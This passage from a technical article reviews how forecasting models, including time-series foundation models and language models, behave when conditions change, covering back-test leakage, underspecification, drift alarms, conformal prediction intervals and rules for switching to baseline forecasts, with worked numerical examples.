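These results don't support leaving a model unchanged when habits change abruptly. In the first month of the French lockdown, updating the electricity model cut its error considerably. Zanotti's measure counts every revision as instability, even one that corrects an error, so it is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

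Users of a frozen foundation model avoid retraining, but they face a similar abrupt change in accuracy when its developer releases a new version. *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Soni, Das and Guduguntla, 2026) compares two versions of Google's TimesFM, dividing each error by the average error of a forecast that repeats the last cycle. Between versions 2.0 and 2.5, this ratio fell from 2.58 to 1.05 for the temperature of electricity transformers but rose from 0.48 to 0.62 for road traffic. The newer version appears to have received a shorter traffic history, which may explain some of the rise.

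Systems built on language models can also break when an outside service changes. Paleka and colleagues wanted to test a leading forecasting system that searches the news, but they couldn't run it because the news service it relied on had changed.

### Why back-tests flatter general models

A back-test measures how well a model would have forecast the past. It is fair only if the model has no information from after the date of each forecast. A language model trained on text up to 2025 has probably learned who won the 2024 US election, so it may recall the result instead of forecasting it. Telling it to answer as if it were 2023 doesn't remove what it learned. Denev makes this point in the Risk.net article, saying that such models "don't have a point-in-time notion".

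Memorizing even some of the outcomes in a back-test can change which forecaster appears better. The Brier score, the average squared error of a probability, is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on questions whose outcomes it hasn't seen, but it has memorized the outcomes of 30 of the 100 questions in a back-test and answers those perfectly. Its score becomes 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. That is better than the score of a human forecaster who gets 0.17 without knowing any of the outcomes, but the model would do worse than the human on new questions.

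Paleka and colleagues avoided this by using only events that happened after every model's training data ended. Williams and colleagues used recent data where they could, and turned raw records, such as lists of fire brigade call-outs, into series that hadn't existed before. As a last resort they added noise or shifted the dates. Shifting the dates puts holidays on the wrong days, which makes general knowledge of the calendar misleading.

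Time-series foundation models have a similar problem, the leakage discussed in the traffic section. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic, transformer and M4 data in their study often appear in pretraining collections. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises organisations to test models on their own data by forecasting from one past date after another. A model can't have learned the exact values of unpublished data, though Hyndman notes that indirect leakage through related series is still possible.

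A narrow model's developer can choose which data to train on, so the studies described earlier could withhold strong hurricanes, large floods and whole seasons and see what the models did without them. Retraining a large language model without any mention of hurricanes would be far too expensive for most researchers. The article on Risk.net describes a compromise, which is to train a small language model on text up to one date, test it, and then train it further. Jeff Shen of the investment company BlackRock compares the result to a high-school student, since a model small enough for this loses much of the general knowledge that makes large models attractive. Test information can still leak into a narrow model's training if a developer mixes dates between the training and test data, but this is easier to find and fix than in a large language model.

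### The dispute over universal forecasting models

Researchers disagree about whether one model should forecast every kind of series. Hyndman, who co-wrote an online forecasting textbook, considers foundation models "a real shift in how forecasts get produced", because an organisation can use one without training anything, but he doesn't think they have yet shown a general gain in accuracy.

Hyndman's main reason is that many studies compare foundation models with badly tuned classical methods. If a foundation model has an error of 8 and a badly tuned ARIMA model has an error of 10, the foundation model appears 20% better. A well-tuned combination of classical models might also have an error of 8, and the gain would disappear. He adds that leaderboards average over many kinds of data and rarely show how a model copes with a sudden change.

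shakoist accepts that the best foundation models beat simple methods on fev-bench, a recent benchmark, but calls the gain modest. Their errors are 35% to 40% lower than those of a forecast that repeats the last season. Whether that is modest depends on how predictable the series are. The electricity model made for MISO, described in the first section, had a skill of 0.42 when each territory counted equally. The baselines and data differ, but a similar figure from a model that has never trained on the series would be useful to anyone without a specialist.

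Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no single design can be the best in every field. Weather models need maps of air pressure and terrain, while financial models need news and orders to buy and sell, and a design that accepts any series usually ignores both. They also argue that records cover too little time, which more frequent measurement can't fix. Ten years of data contain ten winters whether a sensor records every hour or every second. If the error from limited data is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the time the record covers, halving the error takes a record four times as long.

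This limit is less strict when data from many places can substitute for a longer record. River models trained on hundreds of catchments forecast unmeasured rivers well, because each river adds floods that the others never had. Ma and colleagues also point out that competition winners and researchers in finance, weather and health rarely use general forecasting designs. This shows what specialists choose, but some of the examples are old enough to be weak evidence about current foundation models. The M6 competition's results, for instance, came out in 2023, before Chronos.

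Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Position*, calling universal models a "category error". They point out that images share regularities, because a cat remains a cat when it moves across the picture, whereas time series have in common only that they are numbers ordered in time. A flat run of zeros can mean a disconnected battery sensor or a shop closed for the night, and if the numbers are identical, no model can tell from them alone which it is.

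Dai and colleagues support this with a proof that no non-trivial transformation preserves the rules of every possible series, and conclude that a universal model would need an impossibly large amount of data. But the proof covers every conceivable series, and the ones people want to forecast vary far less. Many have daily or weekly cycles, which a model can learn without a rule that holds for every series. Dai and colleagues partly accept this, since they support large models for groups of similar series, such as electricity demand and traffic.

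Their argument about outside events is stronger. Suppose a strike on one day in 50 cuts electricity demand by 10 GW, and nothing in past demand gives any warning. The best forecast from history alone subtracts the average effect, 0.2 GW, every day. Its typical error from strikes alone is then

10 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4 GW

and no amount of training data can reduce it. A message about the strike can. But this limit comes from missing information rather than from universal training. It applies equally to a specialised model, and to a language model that nobody has told about the strike.

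Dai and colleagues also propose judging models by time to recovery, the number of steps after a sudden change before the error returns to its earlier level. Suppose demand falls by 5 GW and the usual error is 1 GW. Ignoring noise, the updating methods in the electricity section would take 16 days to recover if they corrected 10% of the error each day, 3 days at 50% and 1 day at 90%. Recovery time is useful to measure, but on its own it favours the fastest method, which also has the largest errors when nothing has changed.

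Supporters of universal models reply that more data and larger models will eventually cover every field, and that a single model saves work even where it isn't the best. Ma and colleagues doubt that scale will achieve this but agree that general models make attractive low-effort baselines. Dai and colleagues accept that they are useful when a series has little history. TabPFN also had lower errors than a specialised network in forecasting electricity prices, which favours the supporters, but it had the kind of inputs that critics say universal models lack, such as expected wind output.

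### Choosing a model for each series

An organisation with thousands of series can use different models for different series. Soni and colleagues, who work at Google, found that each kind of model did best on at least one dataset. TimesFM 2.0 had the lowest scaled error on traffic, at 0.48 compared with 0.51 for XGBoost. On transformer temperatures, XGBoost had 0.57 and the best foundation model 1.05, although that dataset has only seven series.

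They therefore designed a router, a rule that assigns each series to a foundation model or a specialised one. It uses four features of the series' history, including how much the values vary and how strongly they repeat with the season. The table gives the results for 5,089 traffic and M4 series, with the cost of a specialised forecast set at 1.

| Method | Scaled error | Cost per series |
|---|---|---|
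| Specialised models for every series | 1.178 | 1 |
| Foundation models for every series | 0.989 | 1,000 |
| Router, with 30% of series sent to foundation models | 0.970 | 301 |

The saving follows from the mix, since 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 1 is about 301. The gain in accuracy over using foundation models everywhere is only 2%, and it may not hold up in a stricter test, because Soni and colleagues chose the router's thresholds using the same series on which they report the results. They also left XGBoost out of the router, although it had a lower traffic error than either foundation model they included, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos.

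The figure of 0.989 is also lower than either foundation model achieved alone, since averaging each model's traffic and M4 results over the 5,089 series gives about 1.13 for both. This suggests that the comparison used whichever foundation model did better on each series, which nobody can know in advance. The traffic audit's rule for weekdays and weekends was a fairer test of the same idea, because Bishi and colleagues chose the models on a separate validation period. The rule still lowered the error.

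Among critics of universal models, Ma and colleagues suggest that a language model could examine a dataset and select a specialised model. Dai and colleagues want a language model to process outside news and signal to a numerical model when conditions have changed. Another critic, shakoist, expects general agents to build a small model for each problem, and describes using GPT-5 Pro to design one for about 1.7 million series from a business with many small users. That model shrinks the estimates for short, noisy series towards the average of the others.

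This division of labour would use a language model for what the Context is Key tests suggest it does well, and a fixed calculation for the numbers. The forecasts could still be inconsistent, because two runs of the language model might select different forecasting models for the same series. Saving the choice and changing it only for a recorded reason would keep the daily forecasts repeatable.

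## How to check a forecasting model once it is in use

An organisation usually chooses a model by its score on past data, but models with equal scores can give very different forecasts once conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that training starts from, then determine which of these models it returns.

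Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard epidemic model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. All three versions in the table have a growth rate of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early counts equally well. With R = β × D, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R) / R.

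| Days infectious (D) | Infections per day (β) | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on their starting value of D. Information beyond the case counts, such as how long patients remain infectious, would narrow the choice.

They found the same problem in real data when they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes. The models were all about equally accurate for British people outside the training data, but their accuracy varied much more for people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so a model's accuracy for British people was almost no guide to how well it would work for the non-British group.

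A developer can check for this problem by training the same model several times from different random starts and testing every copy in new conditions. If the copies match on the ordinary test but differ in the new conditions, the training data don't determine how the model behaves there. If they all fail in the same way, missing data or a changed relation is more likely to be the cause. Agreement between copies doesn't show that they are right. For example, anyone who fits the winter line from the first section to the same records by least squares gets the same line and the same wrong forecasts for summer.

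### When better models stay better

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Accuracy usually fell on the unfamiliar data, but the models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data. Plotted against each other on a scale stretched near 0 and 100%, the two accuracies lay almost on a straight line. The R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a newly collected set of everyday images, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

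The pattern did not hold for images of tissue that might contain tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. The new slides differed mainly in how the hospital had stained and photographed them. The pattern was also weak for some kinds of artificial noise.

The two papers' findings can be reconciled because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same score. A large lead on the ordinary test is therefore some reason to expect a lead in new conditions, but a tiny lead isn't.

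Image classification is only indirect evidence about forecasting, but the traffic audit had similar results. In eight of the nine settings that Bishi and colleagues tested, at most one pair of models swapped places in the ranking. In the ninth, San Diego weekends, 5 of the 15 pairs did. All five swaps involved Chronos-2 or TimesFM, which had no recent Saturday in their input, while the other methods had learned from past weekends. Models probably swap places most often when a change removes something that only some of them depend on.

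### A testing procedure

Four steps would catch most of the failures described in earlier sections.

1. Test only on dates later than the training data. A random split puts Tuesday in the training data and Wednesday in the test, and neighbouring days are too alike for that to be a real test. The split also has to allow for the forecast's lead time. A seven-day forecast made on 28 March has its outcome on 4 April, so it can't be a training example if the test starts on 1 April.
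2. Withhold a whole regime, such as a season, a region or the largest floods, then train without it and test on it. This gives an idea of how the model will handle conditions it has never met. Put the regime back before training the version for everyday use.
3. Score each regime separately, and choose the regimes before looking at the results. If each of 20 regimes has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, one of them will on average.
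4. Compare the model with a baseline in every regime.

The table uses invented errors for a year of electricity forecasts to show why the last two steps matter. The baseline for a public holiday is demand on the same holiday a year earlier.

| Regime | Days | Model's MAE | Baseline's MAE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working days | 250 | 1.0 GW | 2.0 GW | 0.50 |
| Weekends | 104 | 1.2 GW | 2.0 GW | 0.40 |
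| Public holidays | 11 | 6.0 GW | 4.0 GW | −0.50 |
| Whole year | 365 | 1.2 GW | 2.1 GW | 0.41 |

The model's skill over the whole year looks good, but on all holidays combined it is less accurate than last year's figures. Halving its holiday error from 6 GW to 3 GW would have lowered the yearly error by only 0.09 GW, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice. Eleven days are also too few to estimate the holiday error precisely. Several years of holidays would give a better estimate, provided people's holiday habits haven't changed.

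### What alarms on the inputs can detect

A model's operator can compare recent inputs with the training data and set an alarm for large differences. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of training and recent readings that fall below any one value. If half of the training temperatures were below 10 °C but only a fifth of this month's are, and the gap is no wider at any other temperature, the statistic is 0.3.

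Such an alarm doesn't need observed outcomes, so it can go off before the first bad forecast. It is good at catching a stuck sensor, a change of units or a temperature above anything in the record. It can also go off for harmless changes and miss harmful ones, as happened with the distances in the traffic audit.

A check on the inputs can miss relation shift entirely, because the inputs need not change. In the first section's insulation example, the statistic would have been zero while the forecasts ran too high. Google Flu Trends was a harder case because searches about flu did rise in the winter of 2012–13. They also rise in a severe flu season, so an alarm on searches couldn't have distinguished relation shift from a severe season.

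Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy without outcomes, for example from its confidence or from how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods for image classifiers, found that they failed when a strong spurious correlation in the training data no longer held in the new data. A correlation is spurious when a feature goes with the right answer in training but has no real connection to it, as with searches for high school basketball in a flu model. Without a strong spurious correlation, the estimates ranked accuracy fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across image categories. A model's confidence is therefore least useful when the model has learned to rely on such a correlation. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, gives a related warning in its title.

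### Waiting for outcomes

When the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome changes, the change shows up in the forecast errors, but nobody can measure those errors until the outcomes are known. An operator can check a day-ahead demand forecast after a day or two. A company that forecasts monthly sales a year ahead has to wait a year to check each forecast, and by then its model has made eleven more. A sudden change appears sooner in the errors of older forecasts, but those errors don't show whether the latest forecasts account for it.

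Tracking errors at the shortest lead time gives an earlier warning, but it can't fully replace checking longer ones, since Chronos-2 failed most badly at the longest lead times on San Diego weekends. Preliminary outcome data also help, as they did with flu, although later revisions can change the apparent error.

Even when outcomes arrive promptly, it takes many of them to show that a model has become less reliable. Suppose a daily forecast range should miss 10% of the time and its true miss rate doubles to 20%. Over 30 days the operator would expect six misses instead of three, but a sound range would have six or more about 7% of the time. Over 100 days the operator would expect 20 misses, and a sound range would have 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time. These figures treat the days as independent, but real misses tend to cluster, so it takes longer to tell a fault from bad luck.

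The period that an operator averages over also matters. If a range misses nothing for 50 days and then misses 20% of the time for the next 50, its average miss rate over the 100 days is only 10%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) therefore looks for the largest departure over many blocks of time with different starting points, so that good and bad spells can't cancel out.

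### Prediction intervals from past errors

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time, such as 90%. Conformal prediction builds one around each forecast from any model, using that model's past errors. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the record and set another part aside as calibration data.
2. Forecast the calibration data and note the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
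3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, take error number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new forecast to get the top of the interval, and subtract it to get the bottom.

With 19 calibration errors, a 90% interval uses the 18th smallest absolute error, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is 2.1 GW, a forecast of 50 GW gets an interval from 47.9 to 52.1 GW.

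The method works because, if nothing distinguishes the new error from the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The outcome falls inside the interval if the new error is among the smallest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, though a poor model gets wide intervals.

But the argument needs the old and new data to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change how probable they are. If conditions have changed, a new error is likely to rank near the top of the old errors instead of being equally likely to take any rank. The winter line had errors of zero on winter days, so its interval would have no width and would miss every summer day.

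Time series are never perfectly exchangeable, because today resembles yesterday more than it resembles a day last year. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a minor problem if the series behaves the same way throughout and the influence of past values fades quickly. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the interval, then stays close to its target, but a distribution shift is a much more serious problem.

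One remedy is to give more weight to past errors made under conditions like today's. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, points out that the standard weights correct for a change in the inputs but can't correct for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, if an operator has no recorded errors from insulated homes, reweighting the old errors won't show how large the errors are for those homes.

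### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the interval according to whether the last one contained the outcome. Their method keeps a level, which is the miss rate that the next interval aims for on the basis of past errors:

next level = current level + step × (target miss rate − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't. With a target and current level of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, a miss gives

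0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055

and a hit gives

0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.105

If an interval wide enough to contain 90% of past errors misses the outcome, the next interval is widened to contain 94.5% of them. If it includes the outcome, the next interval is narrowed to contain 89.5%. One miss raises the percentage by as much as nine hits lower it, so the percentage stays steady over time only if one outcome in ten falls outside its interval.

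This leads to a guarantee that holds for any data at all. With a step of 0.05, the level can never go below −0.05 or above 1.05. Below zero the interval becomes infinitely wide, so it can't miss and the level rises again. Above 1 it is empty, so it always misses and the level falls. Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

0.05 × (misses − 0.10 × T) = first level − last level

If the starting value is 0.10, the right-hand side is at most 0.15, so there can be at most three more misses than planned. A year of daily forecasts can therefore have no more than 39 misses, however much people's habits change. Gibbs and Candès's published bound also limits how far misses can fall below the target. With these numbers, it keeps the average miss rate within 19/T of the target, or about 5 percentage points over a year.

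The guarantee concerns only the average over time, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual one. It allows intervals that contain 96% of outcomes for nine months and 72% during the summer, because (3 × 96 + 72) / 4 = 90. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their tests, which would make the level in this example drift from 0.10 to about 0.18 during the nine good months and back over the summer. The intervals would therefore be narrowest just as the difficult season began. Rare extremes could be missed in the same way, since a year's permitted misses could include every heatwave.

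A larger step reacts faster but makes the interval's width unstable. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. The next seven intervals are infinitely wide, so they are certain to contain the actual demand but are no use to a grid operator.

The method also doesn't change the forecast itself. If demand falls by 5 GW, the method widens the interval until it includes the new demand, but the centre remains 5 GW too high. Updating the coefficients, as the French researchers did during lockdown, moves the centre, and a forecaster can do this as well as widening the interval.

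### Tests on series that change

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of share prices, aiming for 90% coverage. A version with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version strayed from 90% by only about as much as chance would produce. Their charts show four of the 12 shares, chosen because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, so the usual benefit is smaller than the charts suggest. They also averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a month with ten misses instead of two would lower the average by only 1.6 percentage points.

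Stocker and colleagues later tested more methods on a simulated series whose average jumped just as the test began. They did not update the forecasting model. Intervals from the simplest conformal method contained about 84% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%, and those from a version calibrated on only the last 50 points before the jump contained 81%. Adaptive conformal inference stayed near 90% at all three step sizes they tried. Two methods that give recent errors more weight also stayed near 90%, which is puzzling because, according to the paper, these methods used only errors from before the jump.

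Oancea compared seven methods on 48 real economic series, including inflation during the surge of 2021 to 2023. His own method, which combines weights for similar past conditions with an adaptive level, kept coverage closest to its target, with 0.807 on its worst series. A rival method gave narrower intervals, but its coverage was below target on 20 series and fell to 0.750 on the worst. The weights, the most elaborate part of Oancea's method, accounted for only a small part of its reliability.

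Choosing between such methods requires a score that counts both interval width and misses. The Winkler score starts with the width of the interval, and lower scores are better. If the outcome falls outside the interval, the score adds 2/α times the distance by which it missed, where α is the target miss rate. For a 90% interval the multiplier is 20. An interval from 40 to 60 scores 20 if it contains the outcome, but 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 if the outcome is 63. An interval from 35 to 65 scores 30 in both cases, so the narrower interval has the better average score only if such misses are rare.

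*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) applied this score to forecasts of more than 3,000 monthly sales series, up to 12 months ahead. Adaptive conformal inference reached its 90% target, but a simpler method scored better. The simpler method calibrates the intervals for each lead time separately on a rolling window of recent errors, so a forecast 12 months ahead gets a wider interval than one for next month. Even the standard intervals from the ARIMA forecasting model, which assume bell-shaped errors, scored better than the adaptive method. Sabashvili didn't select the series for sudden changes, so the adaptive method had less chance to help.

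EnbPI, a method that draws its errors from many retrained copies of the model, also performed differently in the two comparisons. It coped with the jump in the simulation but missed its target on the sales data. An operator should therefore test several methods on the series in question, and check coverage in each regime as well as overall. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows why overall coverage is not enough, using a simulation where some inputs lead to much noisier outcomes than others. Adaptive conformal inference had reasonable coverage on average, but its intervals were nearly the same width everywhere, so they missed too often where the noise was high. Basing the width on errors from similar inputs largely solved this.

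### When to fall back on another forecast

An alarm is of little use unless the operator has decided in advance how to respond. If the model is known to forecast poorly on certain dates or days of the week, the switch to another method can be automatic, as with the traffic rule that used the historical average at weekends. If an input lies outside the training range, the natural substitute is a physics-based forecast, which is available for weather and rivers but not for electricity demand or web searches.

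When a change can't be foreseen, the trigger for switching to a baseline has to be the model's recent error compared with the baseline's, and it shouldn't react too quickly. Suppose the model's daily error is on average 0.5 GW smaller than the baseline's, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 2 GW. Over a week, the average difference has a standard deviation of 2 / √7 = 0.76 GW, so the model will have the larger average error about a quarter of the time, even though it is better overall. Over four weeks this falls to about 9%. After a lockdown, however, a month is too long to wait, so a sensible rule has two triggers. One switches at once after an error far larger than any in the record, and the other switches after several weeks of slightly worse results. Requiring a longer run of good results before switching back stops the forecast from jumping between models.

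The substitute must not fail for the same reason as the main model. During the French lockdown, last year's average would also have missed the fall in demand, while repeating the previous day's demand would have picked it up within a day. The operator should also keep running the main model in the background to see when its forecasts are accurate again.

A physics-based model can also correct a learned one instead of replacing it. *COmoving Computer Acceleration (COCA)* (2024) does this for simulations of how matter moves in the universe. A neural network makes a first estimate, and a physics solver corrects its errors. Outside the network's training range, eight gravitational force calculations were enough to correct it at all but small scales. This method takes more computation than running the network alone, and it only works where the equations are known.

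The width of the model's prediction interval can also trigger a switch to the baseline. If the model's interval becomes wider than one built the same way around the baseline, and both meet their coverage target, the baseline is the more useful forecast for now. If both intervals are too wide to act on, switching models won't supply the missing information, so the operator needs a larger reserve or a person's judgement.
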